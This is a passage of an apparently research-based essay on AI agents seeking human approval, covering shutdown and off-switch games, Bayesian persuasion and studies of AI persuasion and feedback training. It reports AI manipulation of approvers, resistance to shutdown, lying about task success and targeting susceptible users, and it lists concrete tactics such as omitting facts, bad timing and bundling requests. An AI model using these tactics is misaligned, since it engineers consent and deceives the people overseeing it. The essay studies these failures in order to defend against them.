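Soares and colleagues also prove a result about a shutdown button that closely parallels the incentive to pursue consent. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and then the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent shuts down and receives a fixed score, c. If they don't, it carries on and receives its usual score. The agent can give up some of its score to take a manipulative action that makes the programmers less likely to press the button. They show that if c is low enough, the agent does better by manipulating the programmers.

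Leaving the button unpressed corresponds to a yes, and c corresponds to the ungated alternative. With the earlier numbers, the agent scores 100 if it carries on and 60 if it shuts down. Manipulation raises the chance of carrying on from 30% to 70%, and in this model it lowers the score by 5 only if the agent carries on. The expected score is therefore 84.5 with manipulation and 72 with the default action. Manipulation has the higher expected score as long as shutdown scores less than 91.25.

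Raising c too far causes the opposite problem. An agent that scores more by shutting down gains if the programmers press the button, so it might do harm to alarm them into pressing it. An agent that scored more from refusals than from approvals would likewise have reason to ask in ways likely to be refused. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives in the simplest version of the model, but Soares and colleagues find that their more general method of keeping the agent indifferent creates other problems, and they conclude that no proposal satisfies all five of their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward for an agent to maximize can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward.

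An agent can make a shutdown less likely without manipulating anyone. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make a new subsystem correctable, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is correctable. An agent that backs up the database before asking to delete it is doing something similar.

### When the agent gains from an honest answer

The agent in the 100/60 example scores 100 after any yes, whether or not the approver would endorse the action if she understood it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes this assumption. It describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, which amounts to bypass. It can tell her what it proposes to do and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can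 switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the action has a 70% chance of being worth 50 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −50. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20. If it asks, and she correctly judges whether the action is good for her, she allows it only when it is worth 50, so the expected value is 0.7 × 50 = 35. Asking raises the expected value by 15 because she refuses the action when it would harm her.

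Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, asking her is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot learns something about its own objective from her answer, and by a standard result, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

In the game, the robot can't influence her answer, but the example can be extended so that it can. Suppose the robot can make a misleading request without penalty, and she then allows every good action and 60% of the bad ones. The robot's expected score falls from 35 to 26. If the request is so persuasive that she always agrees, the score falls to 20, the same as for bypass. This robot gains nothing by engineering her consent, because its score depends on what the action is worth to her, not on whether she said yes.

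### When that result stops holding

The result depends on the robot being uncertain. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth 20 to her, but she mistakenly refuses one time in ten. Asking is then worth 18, and acting without asking is worth 20. If something forces the robot to ask, it gains 2 points by preventing the mistaken refusals. It now has an incentive to secure her consent, although its goal is still to help her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of her preferences should wait for her answer only if she is perfectly rational.

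An uncertain robot can also have reason not to ask a person who makes too many mistakes. In the example with a 70% chance of a good action, suppose she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, whichever kind of action it is. Asking is then worth 35 − 50e, which is less than the 20 from acting without asking if e exceeds 30%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

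They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the gain from asking over the best alternative. E[π′] is the average rate at which her probability of allowing an action rises with its value to her, so it roughly measures how closely her answers follow her interests. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from asking when it is less certain and when her answers follow her interests more closely. It loses more when it expects her to overrule a guess it has strong reason to believe.

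Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an overly uncertain robot asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the loss of value is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a capable agent does.

In their model, the robot can learn about her preferences only from her answer. A robot with another source may do better to disable the off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. A system that predicts which permissions people would grant, like the one Wu and colleagues propose, could be such a source.

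The robot may also be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in how programmers specify the possible goals can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues give an example similar to Yudkowsky's happiness story. A system is unsure what gives people the most inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system has reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. In off-switch game terms, none of the goals it considers possible gives it a reason to stop.

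Private information causes another exception, even when the goals match and the person is rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of her operating system, with equal probability. The assistant knows which version the code is for, but only the user knows which version she has, and each version is equally likely. They can't share this information. These are the payoffs if the code runs, and not running it is worth zero:

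| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to agree only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. Bypass is part of the best joint policy here because the assistant knows that the version 1.0 code can do little harm.

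If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always asking becomes optimal again. But Garber and colleagues show that in some games, giving the user more information or allowing limited communication between the two makes the assistant defer less often. Their model also assumes that asking itself carries no penalty, and they cite earlier work showing that the original off-switch result needs this assumption. The assumption fails when a permission prompt interrupts a busy person.

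The robot's reason not to influence her answer also has limits. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that share a person's goals exactly, and find that such an assistant sometimes does best by reducing what the person can observe. For instance, if she makes more mistakes when she has all the information, the assistant may withhold some of it to make her decision easier. She might then agree to something good for her that she would have mistakenly refused if fully informed. Her consent would be engineered, even though the assistant only aimed to help her. An approver who sees only the request can't easily tell this assistant from one that withheld the same facts to win the 40 points.

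## How consent can be won without lying

In the 100/60 example, a misleading request raised the chance of approval from 30% to 70%, and that request need not contain a false statement. An agent that is forbidden to lie still has many other ways to make approval more likely, and salespeople and lawyers use most of them every day.

### What the agent can act on

The coding agent can seek approval to delete a database without saying anything untrue. It can try to change what the approver believes, the form of the decision, the state she is in when she makes it, or what she wants.

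An agent can influence what an approver believes by reporting that nobody has opened a database for six months and leaving out that the auditors will need it in March. It can also skip any check that might turn up a reason to refuse.

An agent can influence a person's decision through how it presents the choice. For example, it can list a deletion ninth among twelve routine clean-up tasks, with one button that approves them all. Wording and defaults have similar effects. "Stop paying for unused storage?" and "Delete the customer records?" might both accurately describe the same action.

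An agent can exploit the approver's state of mind by sending its request at ten to six on a Friday, after she has approved forty others. If she has grown attached to the agent, refusing it may also feel unkind.

The agent can change her wishes by spending months drawing her attention to the cost and untidiness of old data until she wants it gone. This case does not fit neatly with the definition of genuine consent. She would still say yes if she were fully informed and free of pressure, because she now wants the outcome the agent was pursuing. The definition excludes her yes only if being fully informed includes knowing how she came to want this, and if knowing it would change her mind.

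These routes overlap. For example, a true remark that the maintenance window closes in ten minutes changes both what the approver believes and how hurried she feels. Someone who checked only whether the agent's statements were true would find nothing wrong with any of these routes.

### The prosecutor who may not lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that honest evidence can, to some extent, mislead even an approver who reasons well and knows what the agent is after. They describe a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

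The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions by ordering an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent.

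Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation points to as guilty. When it points to guilt, the probability that the defendant really is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor has no reason to let any guilty defendant look innocent, since that would lose him a conviction and make the evidence of guilt less convincing.

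Out of 100 defendants, the investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 3/7 of the 70 who are innocent, which is another 30. The judge convicts these 60 people, knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She makes no error of reasoning, since each person she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty and everyone she acquits is innocent. Her estimates of the chance of guilt average 30%, as they must (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%).

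The investigation doesn't help her. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also be right in 70 if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this example hold in general. When the judge does what the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is right. When she is uncertain, she is on the borderline between two actions, because the prosecutor doesn't need her belief to be any firmer. They also show that the prosecutor gains from persuasion whenever the judge wouldn't do what he wants by default and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't change her action. An approver who refuses unless she sees good evidence usually meets both conditions.

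### An agent that chooses its tests

Suppose an agent wants to install software updates, and 30% of the updates it writes are safe. The approver allows an update if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The program has seven parts, and an unsafe update has one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of them. Testing a part always reveals the fault if it is there. The agent decides how many parts to test, and it tells the approver exactly which ones it tested and the results.

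| Parts tested | Updates that pass, out of 100 | Safe share of those | Updates approved | Unsafe updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 43% | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the most approvals by testing four parts. An unsafe update then passes if its fault is in one of the other three, which happens 3/7 of the time, so the numbers match the prosecutor's. As in the original model, the approver says yes when she is exactly on the borderline. Half of the approved updates are unsafe, so those approvals are engineered, even though the agent has hidden nothing it knew.

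An agent could learn to test four parts without working out the 3/7, because training could strengthen that habit just as it could strengthen a successful way of asking.

### What weakens the result

Kamenica and Gentzkow's key assumption is that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once he has it. Whether an agent gains by running tests in private and reporting only the good news depends on the approver. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that withholding information can count against the person who withholds it. Suppose the agent has tested all seven parts, the approver knows this, and she can verify any result it shows her. If she assumes the worst about every result it leaves out, an agent with seven passes will show all seven, so an agent that shows only six reveals that the seventh test failed.

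This reasoning works only if she knows the missing result exists. It doesn't help in the four-part example, where nobody has tested the other three parts, so the agent has no result to withhold. It also requires her to notice the gap, which is hard when she doesn't know what a complete set of tests would include.

She does better if she chooses the tests herself. In the example, she asks for all seven and approves only the 30 safe updates. A demanding standard of proof has a similar effect. If she announces that she will refuse any update less than 80% likely to be safe, six tests are no longer enough and the agent has to run seven. But she must be willing to refuse an update that has passed six tests and is 75% likely to be safe, even though she would rather install it.

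Choosing the tests requires knowing what could go wrong, and the agent often knows this better than the approver does. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Bayesian persuasion* model, one participant expects that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. That would make it harder both for an agent to find the ideal misleading test and for the approver to find the ideal revealing one.

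Another source of information can help. The prosecutor leaves the judge exactly on the borderline between convicting and acquitting, so any further evidence of innocence will lead her to acquit. A second agent that gained from refusals would have reason to test the three parts that the first one skipped, but a copy of the first agent, which would gain from the same approval, might test the same four.

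More informants therefore don't necessarily provide more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that the effect is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each informant can produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that greater competition tends to reveal more when every informant can run any test, including one whose results are correlated with a rival's to any degree. Even then, full information may require many rivals. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals information about the quality of its own proposal, and disclosure becomes full only as the number of senders grows without limit.

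In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information revealed, and the receiver earned more, but the senders still didn't reveal everything.

### Which levers move people most

The prosecutor's judge reasons perfectly, but experiments with language models can show which routes work on real people. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The experimenters instructed the model to argue for a position, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The experimenters varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

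| Lever | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a system trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (models from commercial developers) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
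| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

For comparison, the average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. An agent that is allowed to discuss its request with the approver therefore probably has more influence than one that, like the agent in NVIDIA's sandbox, can only fill in a form.

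Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that many people fear AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The number of factual claims a model made predicted persuasion better, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more.

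More persuasive AIs also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to invent its information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A ban on lying might therefore reduce an agent's influence very little, if the agent still made as many claims.

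### Expert humans and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

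The experimenters then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

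The restriction changes several things at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If people do judge by length, an agent could win consent with true claims that have almost no bearing on the decision.

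People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Of the methods the experimenters tested, giving people information therefore appears to change opinions the most. This is awkward for a permission gate, because genuine consent requires an informed approver. If designers stop an agent from giving her facts, they remove the ones she needs to refuse as well as the ones that persuade her to approve. An agent can also tell her many true things and still omit the fact that would change her answer, for example by listing 37 true reasons to delete the database without mentioning the auditors.

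### True claims that lead to false beliefs

An AI can change people's minds with evidence, for good or ill. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out which parts mattered, and the effect survived most of the changes. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the effect also doesn't depend on whether people recognise their partner as an AI.

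In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. When allowed to lie, the model raised belief by about 12 points, roughly as much as it lowered belief when arguing against a theory.

The experimenters then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, almost two-thirds less than before. Part of the drop came from the model declining to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, where it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the original.

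The test is imperfect because about 6% of the model's claims were still false, compared with 23% when it was free to lie. Even then, most of its claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and omitting their context. They point out that a fact-checker can't flag a true claim.

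On these figures, a rule against lying is worth having, because it weakened persuasion toward false beliefs and left persuasion toward true ones about as strong. How much it protects an approver probably depends on how often the agent's case rests on falsehoods. A conspiracy theory is nearly always false, so a model that sticks to the facts soon runs out of support for it. But a request to delete a database may have many true points in its favour and one serious point against it, so an agent could argue for it without lying.

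### From opinions to actions

Approving a request is an action, and the methods that change people's opinions may not be the ones that get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people who talked to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, people who had this conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked about something neutral.

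The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the experimenters found no significant correlation between the two effects. Telling the model to give information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. These two strategies work more on the form of the decision than on beliefs. Letting the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The differences are modest and every strategy worked, which suggests that an agent blocked from using one could switch to another and do nearly as well.

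Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This suggests that an agent facing a permission gate might gain most by asking an approver who is already sympathetic and urging her to approve, without trying to change her mind.

Shopping is closer still to a permission gate, because people choose between options that an agent describes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people picked one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that displayed them first but described them neutrally. When the experimenters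 told the chatbot to steer people toward sponsored books, 61.2% picked one.

The chatbots seldom invented facts. They added caveats about the other books and described them briefly and flatly, and these two habits were the best predictors of success. Both are forms of selection. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves during the conversations, so the tactics may not have caused the success. An agent asking permission to delete a database could treat the alternatives the same way, writing a page about deleting it and two sentences about archiving it.

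Warning people and labelling the sponsored books made no statistically significant difference, and 55.5% still chose one. When the experimenters told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, and people correctly identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time. People in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues read this as evidence of real conviction, but the books were picked at random, so it may show only that people found one decent novel about as good as another. An approver choosing between archiving and deleting has much more to lose than someone choosing a book.

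### How far this carries over to an approver

None of the participants in these experiments had to approve an AI agent's action. They were paid volunteers deciding matters that had little effect on them, such as a view on UK policy or how much of a £1 bonus to donate. An approver, by contrast, may be accountable for the result, know the system well and be able to check the agent's claims. Knowledge helped only somewhat in the contest with human persuaders, where the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

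The models were also instructed to persuade, so the studies measure what a model can do when it tries. An agent at a permission gate may not try, even if needing consent gives it a reason to. On the other hand, the instructions in these studies ruled out most of the options an agent would have. The AI couldn't choose when to ask, bundle its request with others or wait until the person was tired. It had one conversation of about ten minutes with a stranger, whereas an agent may send requests to the same approver for months.

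Two limits on AI persuasion in politics matter less at a permission gate. People seldom sit through a long discussion with a chatbot unless someone pays them, which may keep AI from swaying elections, but an approver has to read the agent's request as part of her job. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people from their contest again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. But an agent that asks to delete a database needs the approver to stay convinced only until she approves the request.

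The experiment on donations is perhaps the closest to a request for permission, because it ended in a single decision to give something up. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21 pence more of their £1 than people who had talked about something neutral. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, managed about 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. A careful donor would want that information, and the charity is real, so much of the extra money may reflect genuine consent, though the experiment can't show how much.

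Familiarity with AI could make an approver either harder or easier to persuade. Across four experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Someone who approves an agent's requests every day uses AI often, and she will probably come to trust it too if the requests usually turn out well.

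## What happens when persuasion routes are blocked one at a time

Once a large penalty rules out bypassing the gate in the 100/60 example, the agent's best option is the misleading request, which is approved 70% of the time. Designers who notice this will probably ban it. Suppose the agent has three other ways to make approval more likely without making a false statement. It can send a report that omits the awkward facts, ask when the approver is tired, or keep repeating the request. The numbers are again invented.

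| Request | Chance of a yes | Cost in points | Expected score | Engineered approvals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 70% | 5 | 83 | 40 |
| Selective report | 65% | 5 | 81 | 35 |
| Well timed | 60% | 4 | 80 | 30 |
| Repeated | 55% | 4 | 78 | 25 |
| Plain | 30% | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The last column rests on the same assumptions about the approver as before.

Each ban moves the agent down one row. After three bans it repeats its requests and wins approval 55% of the time, still far above the 30% for a plain request. The bans have lowered its score by 5 points and removed 15 of the 40 engineered approvals. Approval is now slightly better evidence of what the approver wants, since 55% of approvals are genuine, up from 43% at the start.

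A fourth ban would end the persuasion if the table listed everything the agent could do. Otherwise, the agent will use any unlisted route that loses it 4 points and gets a yes more than 40% of the time. The bans also become harder to write. Designers can forbid false statements without losing anything useful, but every report has to select facts, every request has to be made at some time, and an agent may have a good reason to ask again if the situation changes.

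### Two models of a long series of bans

Whether a long series of bans eventually works depends on how much each one closes. Suppose an agent has n persuasion routes, and score each from 0 to 1, where a route at 0 does no better than the plain request and a route at 1 raises the chance of a yes from 30% to 70%. If the scores are spread evenly at random, the best route scores n/(n + 1) on average. Suppose also that each ban closes only the best remaining route and nothing else. After k bans, the expected score of the best route left is

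(n − k)/(n + 1)

With 100 routes and 10 bans, the best remaining route scores 0.89, and the agent still gets approval about 66% of the time. With 1,000 routes and 10 bans, the best remaining route scores 0.99, and the approval rate stays close to 70%. If every route carries a 5-point penalty for the agent, it returns to the plain request only when the best remaining route scores below about 0.31. Designers would have to ban 69 of 100 routes, or 688 of 1,000, to bring the score that low.

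Now suppose that patches generalise, so that each one closes a random half of the remaining routes. Ten patches reduce 1,000 routes to fewer than one, but the early patches have little effect on approvals. After five patches about 31 routes are left, and the best still scores about 0.97. After eight patches about four are left and the best scores 0.8, so the agent gets approval 62% of the time. Designers who judged the patches by the approval rate after the first five would conclude that patching was useless, even though they had already made half the patches needed to close every route.

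This model also assumes that the agent doesn't gain new routes. If the number of routes doubles between patches, each patch cuts 1,000 routes to 500, and the number is back at 1,000 before the next patch. More generally, if each patch closes a fraction f of the routes and the remaining number then grows by a factor g, the number changes by a factor of g(1 − f) each round, so it shrinks only if g(1 − f) is less than 1. With 50% growth between patches, closing half the routes each time still eliminates them, but it takes 23 patches instead of ten. If the number triples between patches, each patch has to close more than two-thirds of the routes for the number to shrink.

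Both models make some assumptions that favor the designers: that someone detects every route the agent uses, that a ban always holds, and that the agent can't combine two weak routes into a strong one. The assumed even spread of scores could make blocking look either more or less effective than it is. If only a few routes work at all, a handful of bans is enough. But in the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the weakest strategy tested won about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best, which suggests that blocking would work less well than an even spread implies.

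So the number of patches designers have made is weak evidence of how safe the gate is. They need to know what share of the untried routes each patch closes, how fast the agent acquires new ones, and how much more often the agent gets approval than it would with a complete request. To estimate the share, they can collect a varied set of routes, patch against some of them, and test the agent on the rest. To estimate the growth, they can repeat the search with a more capable agent. The evidence on patches for reward exploits is mixed. Loopholes kept accumulating for Liu and colleagues, which fits the model where patches don't generalise, but the developers of MiMo-V2.6 patched until their agent found no more exploits.

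### Why a filter on the text can't settle the question

Designers might try to replace many separate bans with a filter, probably another language model, that blocks misleading requests. Suppose the coding agent truthfully writes, "Nobody has opened this database for six months." This doesn't mislead an approver who knows that the auditors need the database in March, but an approver who doesn't know about the audit may conclude that nobody needs it. A filter given only the sentence must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

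A more intelligent filter has the same problem, because the information it lacks is what the approver already knows and believes, which isn't in the text. Designers can give the filter the system's logs and the documents she has already read, but it then has to predict what she will conclude, which is much easier to get wrong than a judgment about wording. They can also have it block every message that might mislead some possible reader, but that would block the sentence about the database and most other true statements that leave out a relevant qualification.

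A filter is still worth having for messages that would mislead almost anyone. But it can't guarantee that the messages it allows are harmless, and an agent under pressure to win approval will tend to find the harmful ones it misses.

Designers can fully block persuasion through text when few messages are possible. If a request form has four yes-or-no fields, there are 16 possible requests, and someone can check in advance what an approver would conclude from each. If the agent may write 200 words using a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to check. NVIDIA's sandbox is close to the four-field form. Even there, an agent that can name its own programs has some control over what the operator reads, and an agent that can choose when and how often to trigger the form has some control over the operator's state of mind.

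A small domain helps for the same reason. If the only gated actions are restarting one of three servers, the designers can write a full description of each action once and leave the agent nothing to add. But an agent can't use a form to report a fact the designers didn't foresee. If the form has no field for upcoming audits, an honest agent can't mention one scheduled for March.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

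Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed having the agent learn from patches so that they generalise, as in the earlier example of the robot that breaks vases. Some generalisation is necessary anyway, since even a ban on breaking white vases has to hold in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong hoped for much broader generalisation, and wanted to know whether enough patches would let an AI infer very different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

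People easily infer a general rule from a specific prohibition. One reader of the proposal gave the example of a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase. The child doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. Current language models can probably handle the vase example too. For a permission gate, the patches might forbid hiding the audit, asking late on a Friday and asking again after a refusal. The general rule behind them would be not to engineer consent.

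Designers write a patch only when they notice something they dislike, so every patch concerns an attempt to engineer consent that they noticed. An agent could therefore learn either "don't engineer consent" or "don't engineer consent in ways the designers notice". Both rules predict every patch equally well, so an agent that starts out giving them equal weight will still do so after a thousand patches. Only cases where the agent engineers consent unnoticed would distinguish the two rules, and designers write no patches for those cases.

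Armstrong worried that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the human. One way to understand this is that an agent that wants fewer patches can get them by behaving better or by keeping its designers unaware. According to another reply to his proposal, learning from patches works well when the rule the designers want is the simplest one that fits, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours, but fails when an undesirable rule is simpler. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest explanation of everything the agent has seen. Similarly, "a yes is what counts" is a simple rule for an agent to learn at a permission gate.

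### What a model learned when its lies were filtered out

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed that when a filter removed one way of winning a thumbs-up from a simulated user, a model found another. Companies have an interest in training on such ratings because users provide them for free.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down. In the four kinds of conversation, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with something harmful, such as drug use; asked for advice about whether to try something harmful for the first time; asked political questions; or asked for help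 booking a ticket with a tool that always failed, which the user couldn't see.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged the therapy users' worst plans and agreed with extreme political views. The booking assistant learned that users disliked hearing about errors, so it told them their booking had succeeded instead.

Not every user would give such feedback, so Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to the other 98%. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible. At a permission gate, an agent could similarly learn which approvers respond to pressure and send everyone else plain requests. If 2% of approvers responded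 to pressure, a test with one randomly chosen approver would miss the problem 98% of the time.

One mitigation mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on the tests as the original model.

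The other mitigation had a second model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low threshold, and one that turned the vetoed conversations into negative examples. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, they stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

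This is a close substitute in the nearest unblocked strategy sense, because the user still didn't learn about the error and the model still avoided a thumbs-down. It was also harder for the veto to detect, since a question about the weather is normal from a booking assistant and is manipulative only because the tool has failed. In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoes removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline examples that got through.

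Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. They argue that training would lead a model to target even a small minority of people who gave such feedback, and they cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters. They also repeated the basic result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These models are all much weaker than those of 2026, so the experiment is best read as an early demonstration of how a filter can redirect training. It doesn't show how often this happens in current models.

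OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI said several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. In 2026, experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues tested patches more directly, and in both, models often replaced a blocked exploit with another. Training a model not to show manipulative intent in its written reasoning carries the same risk, since the model may learn to leave the intent out and keep manipulating.

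### Mitigations that carried over to new tests

The best recent evidence that training can fix more than the cases it targets comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and exploiting a reward. For each behaviour, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), but not the test questions. They also didn't know that the experimenters had held back a further benchmark.

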